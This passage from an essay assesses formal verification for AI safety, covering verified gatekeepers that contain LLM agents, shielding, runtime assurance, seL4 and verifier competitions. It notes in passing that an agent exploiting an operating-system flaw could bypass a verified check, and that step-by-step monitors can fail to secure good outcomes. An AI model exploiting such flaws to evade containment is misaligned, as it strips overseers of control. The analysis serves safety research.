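Ammann responds that engineers can specify something narrower than harm. They can define conditions that the system must never enter, even if some of those conditions would be harmless. The battery controller, for example, needs a limit on frequency, not a general theory of human welfare. Ammann adds that other safety methods also require people to specify what they want from an AI system, and that a written formula can at least be inspected. This approach works well when engineers can list the dangerous conditions, but it helps little with persuasion or with plans whose effects spread through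 society, which are among the reasons people worry about advanced AI.

AI systems could help write the formulas. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that translations from ordinary language into formal language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of such a formula, giving users false confidence. Dickson expects AI to help mainly with proofs, and less with models and specifications. Progress since 2024 is consistent with that, because the most impressive results are in mathematics and software, where people can state the goal exactly.

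Two recent impossibility results suggest limits on the project but may not rule it out. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a fixed formal system cannot settle every case, even with unlimited computing power, because some cases contain more information than the system can capture.

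Neither result prevents engineers from building systems they can verify. A gatekeeper can reject every program it cannot certify, including many safe ones. It could, for instance, require every loop to have a stated maximum number of iterations, which rules out programs that might run forever. The theorems imply that any such gatekeeper will reject some safe programs. How much this matters depends on whether the programs it accepts are good enough for the job.

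### What a small verified component can do

The best argument for the proposals is that a guarantee about a system's actions need not depend on how the system chooses them. Moon and Varshney (2026) prove this for software agents in *Containment Verification*. Their proof covers PocketFlow, a small program through which a language model can act on other software. They treat the language model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. The proof checker, Dafny, must then confirm that for every such action, the surrounding program produces only effects the policy allows.

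Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $100 each and $1,000 a day. The surrounding program records the day's total and blocks any payment that would exceed either limit. A proof that the program enforces these limits has to cover every possible payment request and every possible total, but it doesn't involve the language model.

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to physical systems. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control, levels the wings and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its success shows that the architecture works, but its designers relied heavily on testing, so it doesn't show that proofs about the architecture scale.

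*Shielding* adds a proof. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues described it in 2018 for systems that learn by trial and error. It uses a small model of the safety-relevant part of the environment to find every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that would take the system out of this set.

Suppose, for example, that a water tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds at most two litres a second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. The shield should allow the valve to open only when the tank contains at most 94 litres.

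These guarantees hold only under certain conditions:

- Every effect must pass through the verified component. Moon and Varshney exclude faults in the operating system, and they mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been present for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited such a flaw could bypass the check.
- The component must be able to recognise a violation from the action and the recorded state. It can limit the size of a payment, but it cannot tell whether the invoice is fraudulent or whether an email is deceptive.
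- A safe alternative must always exist. Refusing a payment is usually safe, while an aircraft cannot simply stop.
- For a physical system, the sensors and the model must be accurate enough, and the check must finish before the next action is due.

The competition times give some idea of whether that last condition can be met. immrax analysed five seconds of cruise control in 0.1 seconds, which would be fast enough for a check every second. JuliaReach needed 9.5 seconds to analyse five seconds of quadrotor flight, even from a very small initial set, and the quadrotor's controller acts ten times a second. A gatekeeper for the quadrotor would need a much shorter horizon, faster software or a certificate that engineers had verified beforehand.

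Safe individual actions also do not guarantee a good result. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring is the only approach in its field with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. The survey also describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of their unsafe actions did not reliably lead them to complete their tasks safely. This might happen, for example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, leaving the customer without a ticket even though each decision may have followed the rules.

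### Much larger objects have proofs in ordinary software

Another comparison is software verification, where programmers have proved properties of systems that people use. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of its C code correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years.

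seL4 has also shown that a verified component can contain an unverified one. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter. They gave professional hackers control of one part of the system, and the hackers could not break out of it to disrupt the flight.

CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah tested several compilers with millions of random programs. The team found errors in all of them, but those in CompCert were outside the verified parts. Such proofs evidently make a practical difference, although they too depend on assumptions, such as that the hardware works as described.

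Automatic tools achieve less. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers. It had 36,402 problems in C, and each tool could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem. A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for correctly identifying a fault, but loses 32 for a wrong proof.

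The table gives the scores of the leading actively maintained tools:

| Problems | Best tool | Points | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C programs | UAutomizer | 31,472 | 60,609 | 52% |
| Overflow in arithmetic | UParalizer | 11,049 | 13,281 | 83% |
| Real software systems | Mopsa | 2,746 | 7,140 | 38% |

The real systems include Linux device drivers and a security module from Intel. UAutomizer, the overall leader, scored 730 points on them, or 10%. Wrong answers lose points and the organisers weight the categories, so these shares are not success rates, but they show that real code is still difficult for automatic tools after 15 years of competitions.

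Judging software verification by SV-COMP alone would therefore underestimate it. The seL4 team spent years on one program and supplied intermediate facts that would have been hard for an automatic tool to find. Extra people would help less with a neural network, because its parts have no stated purpose. The success of seL4 supports proposals to verify programs and gatekeepers, but gives little reason for optimism about verifying weights.

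SV-COMP also has better safeguards against false proofs than VNN-COMP. Every problem has an expected answer. In many categories, a tool that reports a proof must also supply a *witness*, a file of facts that helps a second program confirm the result, and the tool earns no points if no checker confirms it. In 2026 the organisers cut the checkers' time limit for these witnesses from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are easier to check. Proposals that rely on AI-written proofs need safeguards like these, which software researchers already use for many kinds of program.

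### How much would a larger budget help?

VNN-COMP probably understates what a well-funded laboratory could verify. The main track has 24 benchmarks with a limit of six hours each, so each tool runs for at most about 144 hours. At roughly $3 an hour for machine rental, that costs a little over $400. Ladner and colleagues still describe the cost of running every tool as high, and they released their evaluation software partly to make it easier to move off Amazon's machines. A leading AI company could easily afford a thousand times the $400, or about $400,000 per tool.

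Whether the money would help depends on how quickly the work grows. If each additional unstable neuron multiplies the cost by b, a thousandfold budget pays for

log(1,000) / log(b)

more of them. The same formula applies to state variables. The table also shows how much narrower the pieces could be if a tool spent the budget on splitting the same initial set more finely.

| How the cost grows | What a thousandfold budget adds |
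|---|---|
| Doubles with each unstable neuron (worst case) | 10 neurons |
| Rises by 10% with each unstable neuron | 72 neurons |
| Rises by 1% with each unstable neuron | 694 neurons |
| Rises twelvefold with each state variable | Fewer than 3 variables |
| Splitting 4 variables more finely | Pieces 5.6 times narrower |
| Splitting 12 variables more finely | Pieces 1.8 times narrower |

The competitions do not measure these growth rates, and the true rate surely differs between networks. But even 694 additional unstable neurons would be less than 2% of the 36,864 neurons outside GPT-2's attention layers.

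Longer horizons are a more promising use of the money. With four state variables, a thousandfold budget would make each piece 5.6 times narrower, allowing about 18 more steps if the computed set grows by 10% per step and about 170 more if it grows by 1%. CORA has already verified CartPole for an initial set 40% as wide as the full one, so that budget might well be enough to verify the full set. It would not close JuliaReach's gap of a trillion boxes on the quadrotor, a gap that CROWN-Reach avoided with tighter bounds.

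The field already gained a speedup of up to this size in 2021, when branch and bound moved to graphics processors. Such gains, together with better algorithms, made ACAS Xu easy. Five years later, the best tool still leaves a fifth of the CIFAR-100 instances unsolved, even though their networks have fewer than four million parameters.

Extra time on the existing problems may also bring only modest gains. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN could solve 42 of the 60 instances within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 38 under the competition's shorter limits.

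The other limits of the competitions are harder to quantify. Small academic teams write most of the tools, and a company could hire many more engineers. But a shortage of programmers is probably not the main obstacle, because two researchers with an AI programming tool built Vibecheck in two months and almost matched the winner. Reused benchmarks can also hide progress once the best tools have solved them. The ReLUSplitter paper says that many existing instances are too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers.

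The record also overstates what is feasible in some ways. Participants choose the problems and tune their tools to them, and many specifications cover input changes too small to matter in practice. A larger budget would help with the proofs, but some of it would have to go to creating harder and more realistic problems.
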